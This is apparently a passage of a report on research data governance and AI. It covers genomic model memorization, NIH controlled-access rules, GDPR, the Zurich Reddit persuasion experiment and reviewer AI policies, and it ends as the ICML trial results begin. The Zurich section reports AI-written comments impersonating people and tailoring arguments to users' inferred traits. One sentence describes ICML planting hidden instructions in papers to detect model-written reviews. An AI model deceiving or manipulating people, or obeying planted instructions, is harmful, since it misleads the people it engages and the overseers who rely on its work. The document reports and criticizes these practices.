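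The same thing can happen with DNA. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026), an October study of a model called Evo 2 7B, recovered long stretches of its training sequences from its output alone. The researchers had the model continue short pieces of DNA many times over and looked for places where the continuations converged. A model that is guessing should give varied answers. DNA has four letters, so the chance that two purely random continuations of 50 letters would match is

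$$\frac{1}{4^{50}} \approx \frac{1}{10^{30}}$$

Real DNA is far from random, and some sequences recur across many species, so agreement only suggests that the model has memorized something. Evo 2 was trained on public genome collections, and the study did not expose patients' private records. But it does show that a genomic model can reproduce its training data, which is a risk if another team trains one on confidential data.

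How often a sequence is repeated in the training data greatly affects how well a model memorizes it. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) describes a way to measure this effect by planting invented sequences in the training data, some once and some many times, and testing how well the model has memorized them. One of its tests is membership inference, which checks whether a particular record was in the training data. An attacker who succeeds at this may learn something private without recovering any DNA. For example, if everyone in the data set had HIV, finding out that a neighbour was in it would reveal the neighbour's diagnosis.

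Sharing the model exposes participants to risk from people they have never heard of. The researchers cannot recall copies of the parameters, so anyone who has one can query the model in private for as long as they like, including with methods developed after its release.

### The NIH rule on human genomic data

NIH has one of the most explicit rules on using data about people with AI tools. It controls access to a very large amount of genomic data. NIH (2026) reported in June that its All of Us program alone had released more than 535,000 whole genomes, linked to nearly 482,000 health records. A person can't change a leaked genome as they could a password, and it also reveals something about their parents, siblings and children, who may never have consented.

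The rule appears in NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025), a notice from March of that year with the number NOT-OD-25-081. Researchers with approved access already had to keep the data from anyone whom their request did not name. The notice explains what this means for AI:

- Researchers may not enter controlled-access data into public generative AI tools, through prompts or any other interface.
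- A generative model that they train on the data, including its parameters, is a data derivative, meaning that it stays under the same restrictions as the data.
- They may train such a model only if NIH has approved that use.
- They may share the model only with collaborators who also have approved access.
- They may not keep the model after the project closes, though they can apply to renew the project.

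Suppose a cardiologist at an American university wants to train a generative model on the genomes of 6,000 people with heart failure, to learn which rare genetic variants are harmful. Under the NIH data use agreement, the cardiologist can apply for the data only if they are a permanent employee at about the level of a professor. Postdoctoral fellows and students cannot apply, but they can use the data under the cardiologist's direct supervision.

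The request includes a one- or two-paragraph description of the project, which should mention the plan to train a generative model. It names the university's information technology director, who must be able to enforce the security rules. An official who can legally bind the university signs it. If the data are limited to health research, a study of heart failure is acceptable, but a model that traces people's ancestry probably is not. A collaborator at another university has to submit a separate request for the same project. NIH then posts a description of the project online and grants access for one year.

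Three months later, a doctoral student cannot work out why a table of genetic variants will not load, and pastes 40 rows of it into a public chatbot. This breaks the rule even if the student deletes the conversation. The university and the cardiologist must notify NIH within 24 hours of identifying the incident, and must send a detailed written report within three business days of that notice. Under NIH's *Genomic Data User Code of Conduct*, researchers who break any of its terms may lose their access. The student could have avoided the problem by describing the columns and pasting in invented rows.

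A model that ran entirely on the university's own secured servers would also have been safe in this respect, because no outside company would have received the data. Commercial models inside a private cloud account are harder to classify. The agreement allows cloud computing if the request names the service and explains its role, but the March notice does not define a "public" tool. The cardiologist should ask NIH for a written answer before using such a model.

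Once trained, the student's heart model needs the same protection as the genomes. The collaborator with approved access can have a copy, but a peer reviewer who wants to test the model needs NIH's permission. A start-up can't buy it, because the agreement forbids selling derivatives at any time. The cardiologist may still publish the findings, which NIH strongly encourages, and a company may develop products from the knowledge gained.

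At closeout, the agreement requires the university to destroy the data and everything derived from them, except encrypted copies of the minimum data needed to meet retention rules or support published results. The university may use these copies only for those purposes and remains responsible for them. The March notice makes no such exception for generative models, so the university may be able to keep the genomes behind a published result but not the model that produced it.

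The cardiologist can put off deleting the heart model by renewing the project every year, but cannot take the model to a new job. Researchers who change institutions must close the project before they move, which would mean deleting the model, and then apply again from the new institution.

This arrangement assigns responsibility more clearly than most journal policies. The cardiologist is responsible for the people who use the data, and the university also signed, so it cannot treat a leak as the student's private mistake. NIH can also take away something the researchers need. The arrangement still depends on somebody noticing the 40 rows and admitting the leak.

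People who build software and databases for NIH's repositories get access under separate terms but face similar limits. Under NIH's *Update to Standard Language for Developer Terms of Access* (2026), their access lasts two years at a time. They may not share derivatives without approval and must destroy the derivatives at closeout. They need a separate research request to study methods with the data.

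### What NIH has done since

NIH intended the limits on sharing and keeping models to be temporary. Its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), issued that May, called them a pause and asked how serious the risk of leakage was and which techniques could reduce it. NIH took comments until mid-July. The March notice keeps the limits in place until NIH issues further guidance. In March 2026 the American Society of Human Genetics was still urging the agency to "begin developing clear policy guidance" on AI and controlled-access genomic data.

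In December 2025, NIH (2025) published a draft Controlled-Access Data Policy that lists 11 types of human data that need protection, including genomic data, personal health data, precise locations and images of the face or head. Researchers could share these openly only if participants had explicitly consented to open sharing and the institution judged the risk to be very low, or if a law or international agreement allowed it. The draft also proposes that anyone with genomic data from at least 100 people should follow the agency's full genomic sharing policy.

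The draft's requirements do not mention AI models. If NIH adopts the draft, many more data sets will be under controlled access, and researchers will want to know whether a model trained on face scans or blood proteins is a derivative too. The March 2025 notice covers only human genomic data and the information that comes with it. The comment period on the draft closed on 18 March 2026, and Harvard Medical School's list of policy changes for its researchers still showed the draft as under consideration in its November update.

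Because of an executive order, US agencies have written "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" since October 2026. Anyone searching for later rules will need the new terms. NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026) changes only the name and keeps the existing legal definition, so the term covers ordinary prediction software as well as the most capable models.

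### European law and "research only" licences

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data in general, so it covers the nurses' answers as well as genomes. It normally allows personal data collected for one purpose to be used only for compatible purposes, but it treats scientific research as compatible if researchers apply safeguards, such as using no more data than they need and replacing names with codes where they can. Health and genetic data need an additional legal ground, such as explicit consent or a law that permits research.

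Sending personal data to an AI service can be lawful under the GDPR. The law distinguishes a processor, which handles data only on the researchers' instructions, from a company that uses the data for its own purposes. A university can use an AI company as a processor if they sign a suitable contract and follow the rules on sending data abroad. The company needs its own legal basis if it also trains its products on the data. A researcher who pastes interviews into a personal chatbot account has usually made none of these arrangements.

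European regulators also judge trained models case by case. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if people are very unlikely to get personal data out of it, whether by attacking it or by accident. The cardiologist's model might or might not pass this test, but under the NIH rule it is a derivative either way.

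Many data sets come with a short licence that allows only research, or only non-commercial research. Many of these licences were written before anyone expected data sets to be used in general-purpose models. A university that trains a model for a study stays within the terms, but many licences do not specify whether a company may then sell a service based on that model. Holders of medical data are often stricter. The team behind MIMIC, a widely used collection of American hospital records, advised in 2023 that its agreement prohibited sending the records to ChatGPT, and pointed researchers to particular cloud services that could keep the records private.

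| | NIH controlled-access genomic data | GDPR | Typical "research only" licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending data to an AI company | Banned for public tools | Possible under a contract that limits the company's use | Depends on the terms; many forbid passing data on |
| Status of a trained generative model | Always a data derivative | Depends on whether it can reveal personal data | Often unclear |
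| Sharing the model | Only with approved collaborators | Needs a legal basis if the model holds personal data | Often unclear, especially for commercial use |
| After the project | Researchers destroy the model | Researchers may keep data for as long as the research needs, with safeguards | Often no end date |

A research licence also gives only the permission of whoever holds the data. In 2016 Microsoft released MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about ten million photographs of some 100,000 people, for academic research on face recognition. The company had gathered the pictures from the web without asking the people in them, who included journalists and critics of surveillance. A researcher could follow the licence exactly without having the consent of anyone pictured. Microsoft withdrew the collection in 2019, but others had already copied it.

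### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich caused an outcry in 2025 by experimenting on people who did not know they were in a study. They chose r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members. People post an opinion there, others argue against it, and the person who posted gives a mark of credit to anyone who changes their mind. To test how persuasive language models were, the researchers ran accounts from late 2024 that posted more than 1,700 comments written by the models.

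The accounts posed as people, including a rape victim and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some comments, a second model read the target's earlier posts and guessed their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, so that the argument could exploit them. The researchers' instructions to this model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and donated their data.

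The team told the forum's moderators about the study only in March 2025, after finishing it, and the moderators told the members in April. The moderators objected that the forum's rules required people to disclose AI-written comments. They also reported that the team had switched from arguments based on general values to personalised ones without going back to the university's ethics committee.

That committee had seen the plan a year earlier. It advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university later gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish its draft, which had reported that the models were three to six times as persuasive as the forum's human members.

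There is a reasonable case for some secrecy in such a study, because people behave differently when they know they are arguing with a machine, and the public has an interest in knowing how well a hostile government could covertly persuade people this way. Ethics committees approve some studies that deceive participants, usually if the risk is low and the researchers explain everything afterwards. But this team was arguing with strangers about subjects such as rape and race. It also had another option, since OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on questions from the same forum by showing the replies to paid evaluators instead of posting them.

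The researchers said that they had read every comment before posting it. By the standards of the AI policies discussed earlier, this was substantial human involvement, but the forum's members still had not agreed to take part. The case also shows how much the NIH system depends on NIH holding the data. NIH could have refused the cardiologist's request, but the forum's posts were public, so the Zurich team did not need anyone's permission to access them.

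### Protecting participants and checking results

The NIH rule protects participants but makes the research harder to check. Once the heart model is gone, nobody can run it again to see whether it gives the results in the paper. Another group could request the same genomes and train a new model with the published code. But training involves random choices, so the new model would differ somewhat. If it performed worse, nobody could tell whether the first team had made an error or had been lucky.

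In its *Response to RFI NOT-OD-26-023* (2026), AMIA, an association of more than 6,000 health informatics specialists, asks NIH to explicitly support AI development that is secure and reproducible. It also asks NIH to clarify whether two existing arrangements, data enclaves and federated analysis, would meet its requirements. A data enclave is a secure computer system that researchers log in to so they can analyse data without taking a copy away. In federated analysis, the data stay at the hospitals, researchers send their program to each hospital, and only the results come back.

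An enclave would suit the heart model. A reviewer with permission could test it there on new cases, and the administrators could limit and record the queries. Extraction would still be possible, but a reviewer who tried it would leave evidence in the query records.

More broadly, AMIA asks NIH to set protections according to risk rather than type of data. There is a good scientific case for this. A model trained only once on each genome poses a very different risk from one that can reproduce whole chromosomes, but both are data derivatives under the present rule. Planted test sequences could help to tell them apart. However, a doctoral student can follow a flat ban without expert help, whereas a risk-based rule requires somebody competent to estimate the risk. A model that resists current attacks may also be vulnerable to later ones, which matters a great deal if thousands of people have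 downloaded it but little if it is kept in an enclave.

One of the techniques that could reduce the risk comes with a mathematical guarantee. Differential privacy adds carefully measured noise during training, so that the finished model is almost equally likely whether or not any one person's data were included. If $D$ and $D'$ are two data sets that differ by one person, and $S$ is any set of possible outcomes of the training $M$, then

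$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S)$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an outcome that has a 10% chance when a patient's genome is left out of the data has at most about an 11% chance when it is included. Taking part therefore adds little risk for the patient, however skilled the attacker is.

The noise makes the model less accurate, and in genetics the loss is greatest for rare variants. In a letter included in NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information*, the American Society of Human Genetics says it considers these variants especially important for understanding disease. It wants researchers to be able to share summary statistics even for variants found in a single person, and argues that the risk of identifying anyone from such statistics is very low. But differential privacy is meant to hide patterns that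 come from one person, so a model with strong protection would learn little from that patient. The cardiologist's search for rare variants would lose much of its value.

The society wants limits on AI access to the data. It asks NIH to clarify when AI systems may "access, process, or learn from" the data, and to publish the penalties for misuse. It wants every user to promise not to identify participants, because somebody could match the data against consumer DNA companies' databases. These requests are reasonably consistent, since statistics about thousands of people can be open while models that may contain individual records require a login.

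Many of the 142 comments on the draft were about cost. Lucina Uddin of the University of California, Los Angeles, objected that researchers with fewer resources cannot easily meet the federal security standard that NIH expects. Susan Tapert, who helps lead brain studies whose data thousands of researchers use each year, argued that the government wrote that standard for information that could affect national security, and that it is excessive for data without names. FABBS (2026), a federation of societies in the behavioural and brain sciences, warned that data analysis could become concentrated in a few rich institutions. AAMC, which represents American medical colleges, reported that researchers found critical details and definitions in the draft unclear.

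The cost also limits who can check scientific results. If only ten universities can afford to hold the data behind a result, only their researchers can test it, and some of them probably worked on the original study. Funding shared enclaves would help more than weakening security, because a small college could log in to one without building its own secure system. AMIA asks for sustained funding of this kind.

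NIH may not need a new policy to save the heart model. Its data use agreement already lets the agency tell researchers in writing to transfer data derivatives to one of its controlled-access repositories before they close a project. If NIH used this power for models that support published results, the cardiologist could deposit the model and delete the local copies. A critic could then request access to the model the same way they would request access to the genomes. The repositories would need money and staff to store and run the models, and NIH would have to decide how many queries to allow. Deleting the model or releasing it to the public cannot be undone, but if the model were in a repository, NIH could still do either once it knew more about the risks.

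## Limits on giving manuscripts and unpublished work to AI tools

The cardiologist's manuscript about the heart model also needs protection, this time for its authors' sake. Before publication, a journal will send it to a few reviewers, who often work on the same questions and may be competitors. ICMJE regards a submitted manuscript as the authors' privileged communication, shared with the journal for assessment. The people who assess it may not pass it on or use it for themselves.

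Grant applications are usually more sensitive than manuscripts because they set out what a scientist hopes to do over the next few years, and a rival who reads one could start the work first. A manuscript reports finished work, and if its authors have already posted it as a preprint, a reviewer who uploads the same text to a chatbot reveals nothing new.

When chatbots first appeared, some reviewers gave little thought to sharing unpublished work with them. Kaiser (2023), in *Science funding agencies say no to using AI for peer review*, describes an April 2023 conference where a scientist praised ChatGPT as indispensable for reviewing NIH applications. A reviewer could paste in the abstract, aims and research strategy and ask for an evaluation. Other listeners nodded, but the neuroscientist Greg Siegle was alarmed, and a letter from Siegle probably helped lead NIH to ban the use of AI in peer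 review that June.

### What can happen to an uploaded manuscript

The company that runs a chatbot normally keeps a copy of what users enter, at least for a while. Whether a manuscript entered there stays confidential then depends on the company's staff and security, and on the courts. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep consumer chats for several months, including chats that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case.

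If the company also trains on the text, some of it may influence a later model. That model is unlikely to reproduce word for word a manuscript that one reviewer entered once, since models mostly memorize text that appears repeatedly in their training data. Ideas are harder to trace than exact wording. A model might suggest to a rival that a certain gene deserves a closer look, and the rival could not find out, even by asking the model, whether the suggestion came from an unpublished paper.

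Inventors could also lose patent rights. European law requires an invention to be new on the day the inventor applies for the patent, so an earlier public disclosure can ruin the application. US law gives inventors a year to apply after their own disclosure. Sharing a manuscript with a company that is bound to secrecy probably does not count as public disclosure, but this is less clear if the company's terms let it reuse what people type. Scientists can avoid the problem by applying for a patent before they submit a paper, but they can't do this before submitting a grant application for an invention they have yet to make.

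Scientists also care about priority, the credit for finding something first. A dispute in autumn 2026 showed how hard it is to establish what happened once someone has entered unpublished work into a chatbot.

### The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme system

On 23 September, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA data for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system combines a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that writes DNA from an RNA template), a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The repeats resemble part of CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

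Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that his team already knew about the system. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports his comments to *The New York Times*. Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022, and his team had known about the repeats for more than a year but had published nothing. The team regularly used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with Claude. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this information.

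Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing the system, that Claude was not trained on any user transcripts, and that the company's molecular biology team has no access to them. Mestre's work was unpublished, so the first statement does not contradict him. The other two, if correct, rule out the obvious ways his notes could have reached the project.

In October, Mestre gave CNN a more cautious account. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), he had kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems in a private Claude account, and considered Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". But he did not accuse the company of deliberately taking his work, and acknowledged that he could not prove that it had. He thought it more plausible that the search had relied on much more existing knowledge and human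 direction than Anthropic's description suggested.

Some evidence supports that view. Anthropic's technical report separates a search that ran without human intervention from a later phase in which the scientists directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code. One outside researcher pointed out to CNN that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely".

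Claude could also have reached the result without help from Copenhagen. Earlier studies had already identified the reverse transcriptase. The agents collected more than 200,000 enzymes of this broad type and narrowed them down to 20 candidates, and one agent reported that it could see the repeats "by eye". Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told *The New York Times* that many people in the field knew about these systems. When several groups study similar data, two of them may well notice the same pattern.

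Coincidence therefore seems the most likely explanation, but outsiders cannot confirm it because the statements about training and access come only from Anthropic. The company's general terms do not confirm them either, because in 2025 it began asking consumer users whether it could train future models on their chats. An independent auditor could check both statements if given the training records and staff access logs. Someone would also need to compare Mestre's drafts with Anthropic's report to see how similar the findings are, which no outsider had been able to do by mid-October.

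Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports that Mestre has stopped using Claude despite Anthropic's denial. A dated preprint would have shown who noticed the repeats first, but it would also have revealed them to competitors. Mestre chose to put his own work into Claude, but when a reviewer uploads a manuscript, its authors have not made that choice and will probably never learn of the upload.

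### Bans on uploading

NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (NOT-OD-23-149, 2023) forbids reviewers from using generative AI to analyse grant applications or write critiques of them. Reviewers may not give online AI tools any content from an application, or even its "original concepts". A reviewer who asks a chatbot whether a certain virus could carry a certain gene into heart cells breaks the rule if the idea came from the application, even if they paste none of its text. Reviewers and members of NIH's advisory councils must sign an agreement that includes the ban. NIH may make exceptions for people who need the technology because of a disability and tell the official in charge before using it.

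NIH justifies its ban by saying that AI tools offer no guarantee of where data will go or who will see them. NIH Center for Scientific Review's *Using AI in Peer Review Is a Breach of Confidentiality*, a blog post, makes the same case. This reasoning does not fully justify the ban, because reviewers may not use AI for a critique even if the model runs on their own computer and sends the application nowhere. The wider ban would make more sense if NIH also wanted people to do the judging, but the notice defends it only on grounds of confidentiality.

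The US National Science Foundation (NSF) worded its rule more narrowly. *Notice to Research Community* bars reviewers from uploading proposals to "non-approved" generative AI tools because NSF says it cannot stop outside companies from recording and sharing what they receive. Since the ban covers only non-approved tools, NSF can approve a tool later without rewriting the rule.

Elsevier lets reviewers use a private AI tool to improve the language or structure of a report they have written, according to *Using AI in peer review with confidence* (Panda, 2026). A private tool is one that does not retain, reuse, share or learn from what people enter. Even with a private tool, reviewers may not paste in any part of the manuscript or include its data or findings in a request.

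This rule is hard to follow because a good review discusses the paper's findings in detail. Suppose a reviewer of the blood-pressure trial writes, "The reported effect of 6 points leaves out the 20 patients who stopped taking the drug." The sentence contains two unpublished facts, so the reviewer has to polish it without AI. The reviewer could use AI on a comment such as "Please explain how you handled missing data", but that comment needs little polishing. The rule most disadvantages reviewers who write in a second language.

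### Permission if the tool is safe enough

ICMJE lets reviewers upload a manuscript to an AI system if the system assures confidentiality or the authors explicitly agree. It does not say what counts as adequate assurance, and it expects each journal to have its own policy.

ICML, a machine-learning conference that received 24,661 submissions in 2026, did write a definition. Under its permissive policy, reviewers could feed papers to a privacy-compliant model for a few purposes, such as understanding the argument. ICML used this term for tools whose providers do not train on what users enter and limit how long they keep it. It counted three kinds of service as compliant:

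- enterprise or institutional subscriptions
- consumer subscriptions whose user has explicitly opted out of training
- models that reviewers or their institutions host themselves

ICML acknowledged in brackets that its definition is "an oversimplification." The definition sets no maximum for retention, so a service that deletes text after a day and one that keeps it for five years could both qualify. It also treats a model on a university's own servers the same as a personal account in which the reviewer has changed one setting. A manuscript given to the university's model never leaves the university, whereas using the personal account gives a company a copy, and the authors depend on the reviewer having found the right setting.

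Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) acknowledged in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* that ICML could not realistically enforce the use of privacy-compliant models. They were prepared to trust reviewers on this, as conferences had always trusted them to keep papers confidential.

| Rule | May a reviewer upload the submission? | Who judges whether the tool is safe? |
|---|---|---|
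| NIH | No | Nobody, since the ban has no exception for safe tools |
| Elsevier | No, even if the tool is private | The reviewer, for text that reveals nothing from the manuscript |
| ICMJE | Yes, if the tool assures confidentiality or the authors explicitly agree | ICMJE leaves this to the journal's policy |
| ICML, conservative policy | No | The question does not arise |
| ICML, permissive policy | Yes, to a privacy-compliant model | The reviewer, using ICML's definition |

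Reviewers can follow a ban without reading a company's terms of service, and authors get a clear promise. But reviewers who want help may use a chatbot anyway, and someone secretly breaking the rules has no reason to choose the safest one. A total ban is also somewhat inconsistent with how journals already handle manuscripts. They keep them in submission systems run by other companies, send them to outside services for plagiarism checks, and email them to reviewers whose email may be hosted by Google or Microsoft. Journals accept these risks because contracts govern most of the arrangements.

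The best solution would be for the journal to supply the tool. The publisher could then negotiate how long the AI provider keeps manuscripts, and would have to answer to authors if something went wrong. Reviewers would only have to keep manuscripts within the journal's system. Elsevier is working on adding AI for reviewers to its editorial systems. Until journals provide such tools, a reviewer who cannot confirm how a service handles data should not give it the manuscript.

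### How ICML asked authors for consent

Authors submitting to ICML could require reviewers to follow the conservative policy, which banned LLMs altogether, or allow the permissive policy as well. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that authors required review without LLMs for 7,041 of the 23,918 main-track papers (29.4%) and allowed the permissive policy for the other 16,877.

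If a paper required ICML's conservative policy, every author who was also a reviewer had to be willing to review without LLMs. ICML needed this rule to find enough such reviewers, because only 16.2% of those who stated a preference favored the conservative policy. Respondents to its survey of past reviewers considered the arrangement fair.

It did make refusing harder for researchers who relied on a model to write reviews in English, because they had to give up that help to keep their own papers out of other people's models. Some of the 70.6% may therefore have agreed reluctantly. In a survey before the conference, about half the respondents said they would require the conservative policy as authors, even after being reminded of the obligation. But only 74 people answered, so the difference may be due to chance, or the people who replied may have felt more strongly than the rest.

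ICML did not publish authors' choices about LLM use or show them to reviewers or area chairs, so nobody could hold a refusal against the authors. The organizers also respected refusals in their own experiment, which randomly moved a tenth of the papers that allowed LLMs to the conservative policy but moved none in the other direction.

Reviewers wrote roughly 53,000 reviews under the conservative policy, which banned LLM use, and 34,000 under the permissive one, largely because half of them had accepted either policy and the conference could assign them where it needed them. The ban did not guarantee that a paper stayed out of a model. In a later anonymous survey, 22.5% of respondents who had reviewed under the ban admitted using an LLM.

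The choice was still crude, because authors could not allow a model on a university server while refusing a consumer chatbot. They also could not consent for everyone with an interest in the paper. A company that had paid for the work might have a patent to protect, and a medical case report might describe a patient who had agreed only to publication in a journal.

### Detectors and research on reviews

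A reviewer who suspects that a model wrote a paper may want to run it through an AI-text detector, a classifier that estimates whether a text came from a person or a model. Most detectors run on a company's servers, so using one gives the manuscript to an outsider, just as asking a chatbot for a summary would, even if the reviewer is trying to protect the journal. Editors who want to use a detector can sign a contract with the provider and tell authors in advance. ICML's hidden-phrase test doesn't require an outside provider. It plants an instruction in a paper that makes a model insert chosen phrases into a review, and the conference can search the reviews for those phrases itself.

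Reviews are also confidential, though less uniformly. Many journals never publish them. ICLR posts all its reviews publicly, including those of rejected papers. ICML releases the reviews of accepted papers, which made up 6,552 of the 24,661 submissions in 2026. Kim and colleagues could study all 90,822 main-track reviews because they ran the study with ICML's organizers, several of whom were co-authors.

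The University of Pennsylvania's institutional review board approved the experiment. ICML had also warned participants in its published policy that organizers might assign reviewers to policies at random, analyse the data and publish the results. Authors and reviewers could state a preference about LLMs but could opt out of the analysis only by leaving the conference. That seems acceptable for a study that respected their stated limits and reported averages, and the study was far more open than the Zurich experiment on Reddit. For the survey that followed, the researchers asked respondents for informed consent and collected their answers anonymously. They used LLM-based tools to help sort the written comments and checked the results themselves.

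To estimate how many reviews involved AI, the study's researchers sent the full text of a sample to Pangram, a commercial detector. They began with 800 reviews, including some of papers whose authors had required the conservative policy, and later added more. Reviews usually summarize the paper, and most papers at ICML are rejected, so some of this text probably described unpublished work. ICML had announced that it would use automated detection tools that respected confidentiality, but its policy did not name an outside company. Adding a sentence with the company's name and how long it would keep the text would have let authors consider this before they submitted.

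## What human reviewers may hand over to a model

A reviewer who is allowed to put a manuscript into a model could ask it for anything from an explanation of one equation to a complete review. Most rules let the model help the reviewer understand the paper and polish the review, but leave it to the reviewer to judge the paper's strengths and weaknesses and decide whether to accept it.

How much help reviewers may get from a model depends on the field. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, read the rules for reviewers at 63 AI conferences and 48 leading medical journals in May 2026. They found that 28 of the journals (58%) banned AI use, compared with only 13 of the conferences (21%). Another 18 journals and 32 conferences allowed some uses, and 17 conferences had no policy. Most of the journals that allowed some uses still forbade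 uploading the manuscript, which leaves reviewers little except help with wording. ICMJE does not list permitted tasks and defers to each journal's policy.

Computer science venues vary widely in how strictly they limit reviewers' use of AI. ACM lets reviewers use generative AI only to improve the quality and readability of their reports, and only after removing anything confidential. Kim and colleagues compared policies across the field and found that some conferences also let reviewers ask a model about background concepts, and that ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers on language processing, permits tools that help check proofs. A few conferences don't forbid any particular task and rely on disclosure and the reviewer's accountability.

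### ICML's two lists

ICML's permissive policy is one of the most detailed attempts to separate assistance from judgment. Reviewers could ask a model to clarify points in the submission, explain concepts, find related work and point out overlaps with it, and polish the finished review. They could not ask it to do any of the following:

- summarize the paper
- assess its quality or significance
- identify its strengths and weaknesses
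- suggest key points or an outline for the review
- suggest questions for the authors
- write the review

ICML also published an example of how to work within these limits. The reviewer reads the whole paper with the model open for questions, then stops using the model and writes a summary, the strengths and weaknesses, an overall judgment with three main reasons, and questions for the authors. The reviewer returns to the model only after that, to polish the review.

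The organizers had doubts about allowing polishing, because it rules out some methods of detecting forbidden use. In their surveys of past reviewers, about 70% said they were likely to use a model for it. About 40% would be hampered without help with writing and might stop reviewing, according to Agarwal and colleagues. Summarizing was the most popular task after those ICML allowed, but the organizers excluded it to keep human assessment at the centre of reviewing. Another, practical reason is that ICML's review form asks for a summary in the reviewer's own understanding, which an area chair can use to check quickly that the reviewer has read the paper. This check would not work if a model wrote the summary.

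The line between permitted and prohibited requests is hard to follow in places. Suppose ICML's permissive policy applied to the blood-pressure trial, and a reviewer asked a model how many patients the main analysis included. The policy would allow this clarifying question. The answer is 180, but the trial enrolled 200, so any competent reviewer would ask about the other 20. Asking the model whether anything was wrong with the analysis might have produced the same criticism, but it would have broken the rule, because the reviewer would not have needed to know what to ask or recognize what the answer meant. Related work is a harder case, because listing a paper's overlaps with earlier papers already involves most of the work of judging its originality.

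Polishing can also change what a review says. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, found that models may add content if the reviewer uploads the paper or does not explicitly tell the model to preserve the meaning. A reviewer who follows ICML's example in a single conversation will already have uploaded the paper. It would be safer to polish the review in a new conversation and compare the polished version with the original line by line.

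### Rules that ask for evidence

For its 2027 conference, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* permits "limited and responsible use" of AI without listing permitted tasks. Reviewers who use a model to generate or edit any part of a review must also submit the original assessment they wrote themselves and their exchanges with the model. If they polished the review over several turns, they should include what they entered each time. The same rule applies to area chairs.

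Authors do not see this material, but senior area chairs and programme chairs may use it to check the quality and integrity of the reviews. ICLR treats it as misrepresentation if a reviewer used AI to write the "original" assessment, or if that assessment differs substantially from the final review, and may desk-reject all the reviewer's own papers. ICLR also encourages reviewers to submit their unedited text without using a model.

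This requirement adds very little work for a reviewer who wrote a rough review first and then had a model correct the English. A reviewer who did not form an opinion has to invent one, or fake it with a model and hope that nobody notices. The requirement therefore puts most of the work on the people it is meant to deter. It also gives the chairs something to examine, which a ticked box saying "I used AI only for polishing" does not.

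The rule about mismatches could discourage useful changes of mind. Suppose a reviewer praises a proof in the original assessment, then sees in a model's output that one step divides by zero. The reviewer checks the step, confirms the error and recommends rejection. The two texts now differ substantially, although the reviewer has done what an editor would want. The record of the conversation would show why the reviewer's view changed, so the chairs should read it before they treat the mismatch as an offence.

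PREreview, a website where people publish reviews of preprints, makes AI use visible to every reader. Sansing (2026) explains in *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews* that the site revised its policy in October after finding reviews that seemed to involve undeclared AI, and reviewers who declared their use properly but published many reviews very quickly. Reviewers must now declare AI use if a model generated ideas, structured the review, or polished or translated the whole text, or if they relied on a model because they lacked expertise in the subject. They need not declare occasional help with a few sentences, because PREreview does not want readers to be biased against people who write in a second language.

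A review declared as AI-assisted carries the label "AI-supported review" near the top. PREreview puts it in the public domain and does not add it to the reviewer's ORCID record, the online profile where researchers collect credit for their work. Reviewers who honestly disclose their use of a model therefore lose this credit, whether the model translated their carefully reasoned Portuguese review or found all the faults for them. PREreview invites people to publish in their own language instead, but this solves the problem only if the preprint's authors can read that language.

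The policy is also unclear about the most extreme case, giving a model an entire preprint and asking for a review. It forbids this, but it also lists asking a model to review a preprint among the uses that reviewers must declare, so in practice reviewers break the policy only by failing to declare it.

| Rule | Help with understanding the paper | Polishing | Criticism and verdict | Who learns of the AI use |
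|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | No | Yes, without confidential content | No | No general requirement to disclose |
| ICML 2026, conservative | No | No | No | Nobody, since the policy allows no use |
| ICML 2026, permissive | Yes | Yes | No | No requirement to disclose |
| ICLR 2027 | Not specified | Yes, with the original text | Not specified, but the reviewer must write an assessment first | Senior area chairs and programme chairs |
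| PREreview | Not specified | Yes; reviewers declare it if it covers the whole review | Reviewers must declare it | Every reader |

Under QIP's *Policy for AI in Reviewing*, written for a 2027 conference on quantum information, reviewers state the nature and extent of their AI use in a field of the review form that the whole programme committee can see. This audience for the disclosure falls between those of ICLR and PREreview. It seems the most useful arrangement for a conference, because the people who weigh the reviews against each other can consider the AI use while they discuss the paper.

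### What the ICML trial found

The ICML trial that Kim and colleagues reported in September had two parts, one that randomized papers and another that randomized reviewers.

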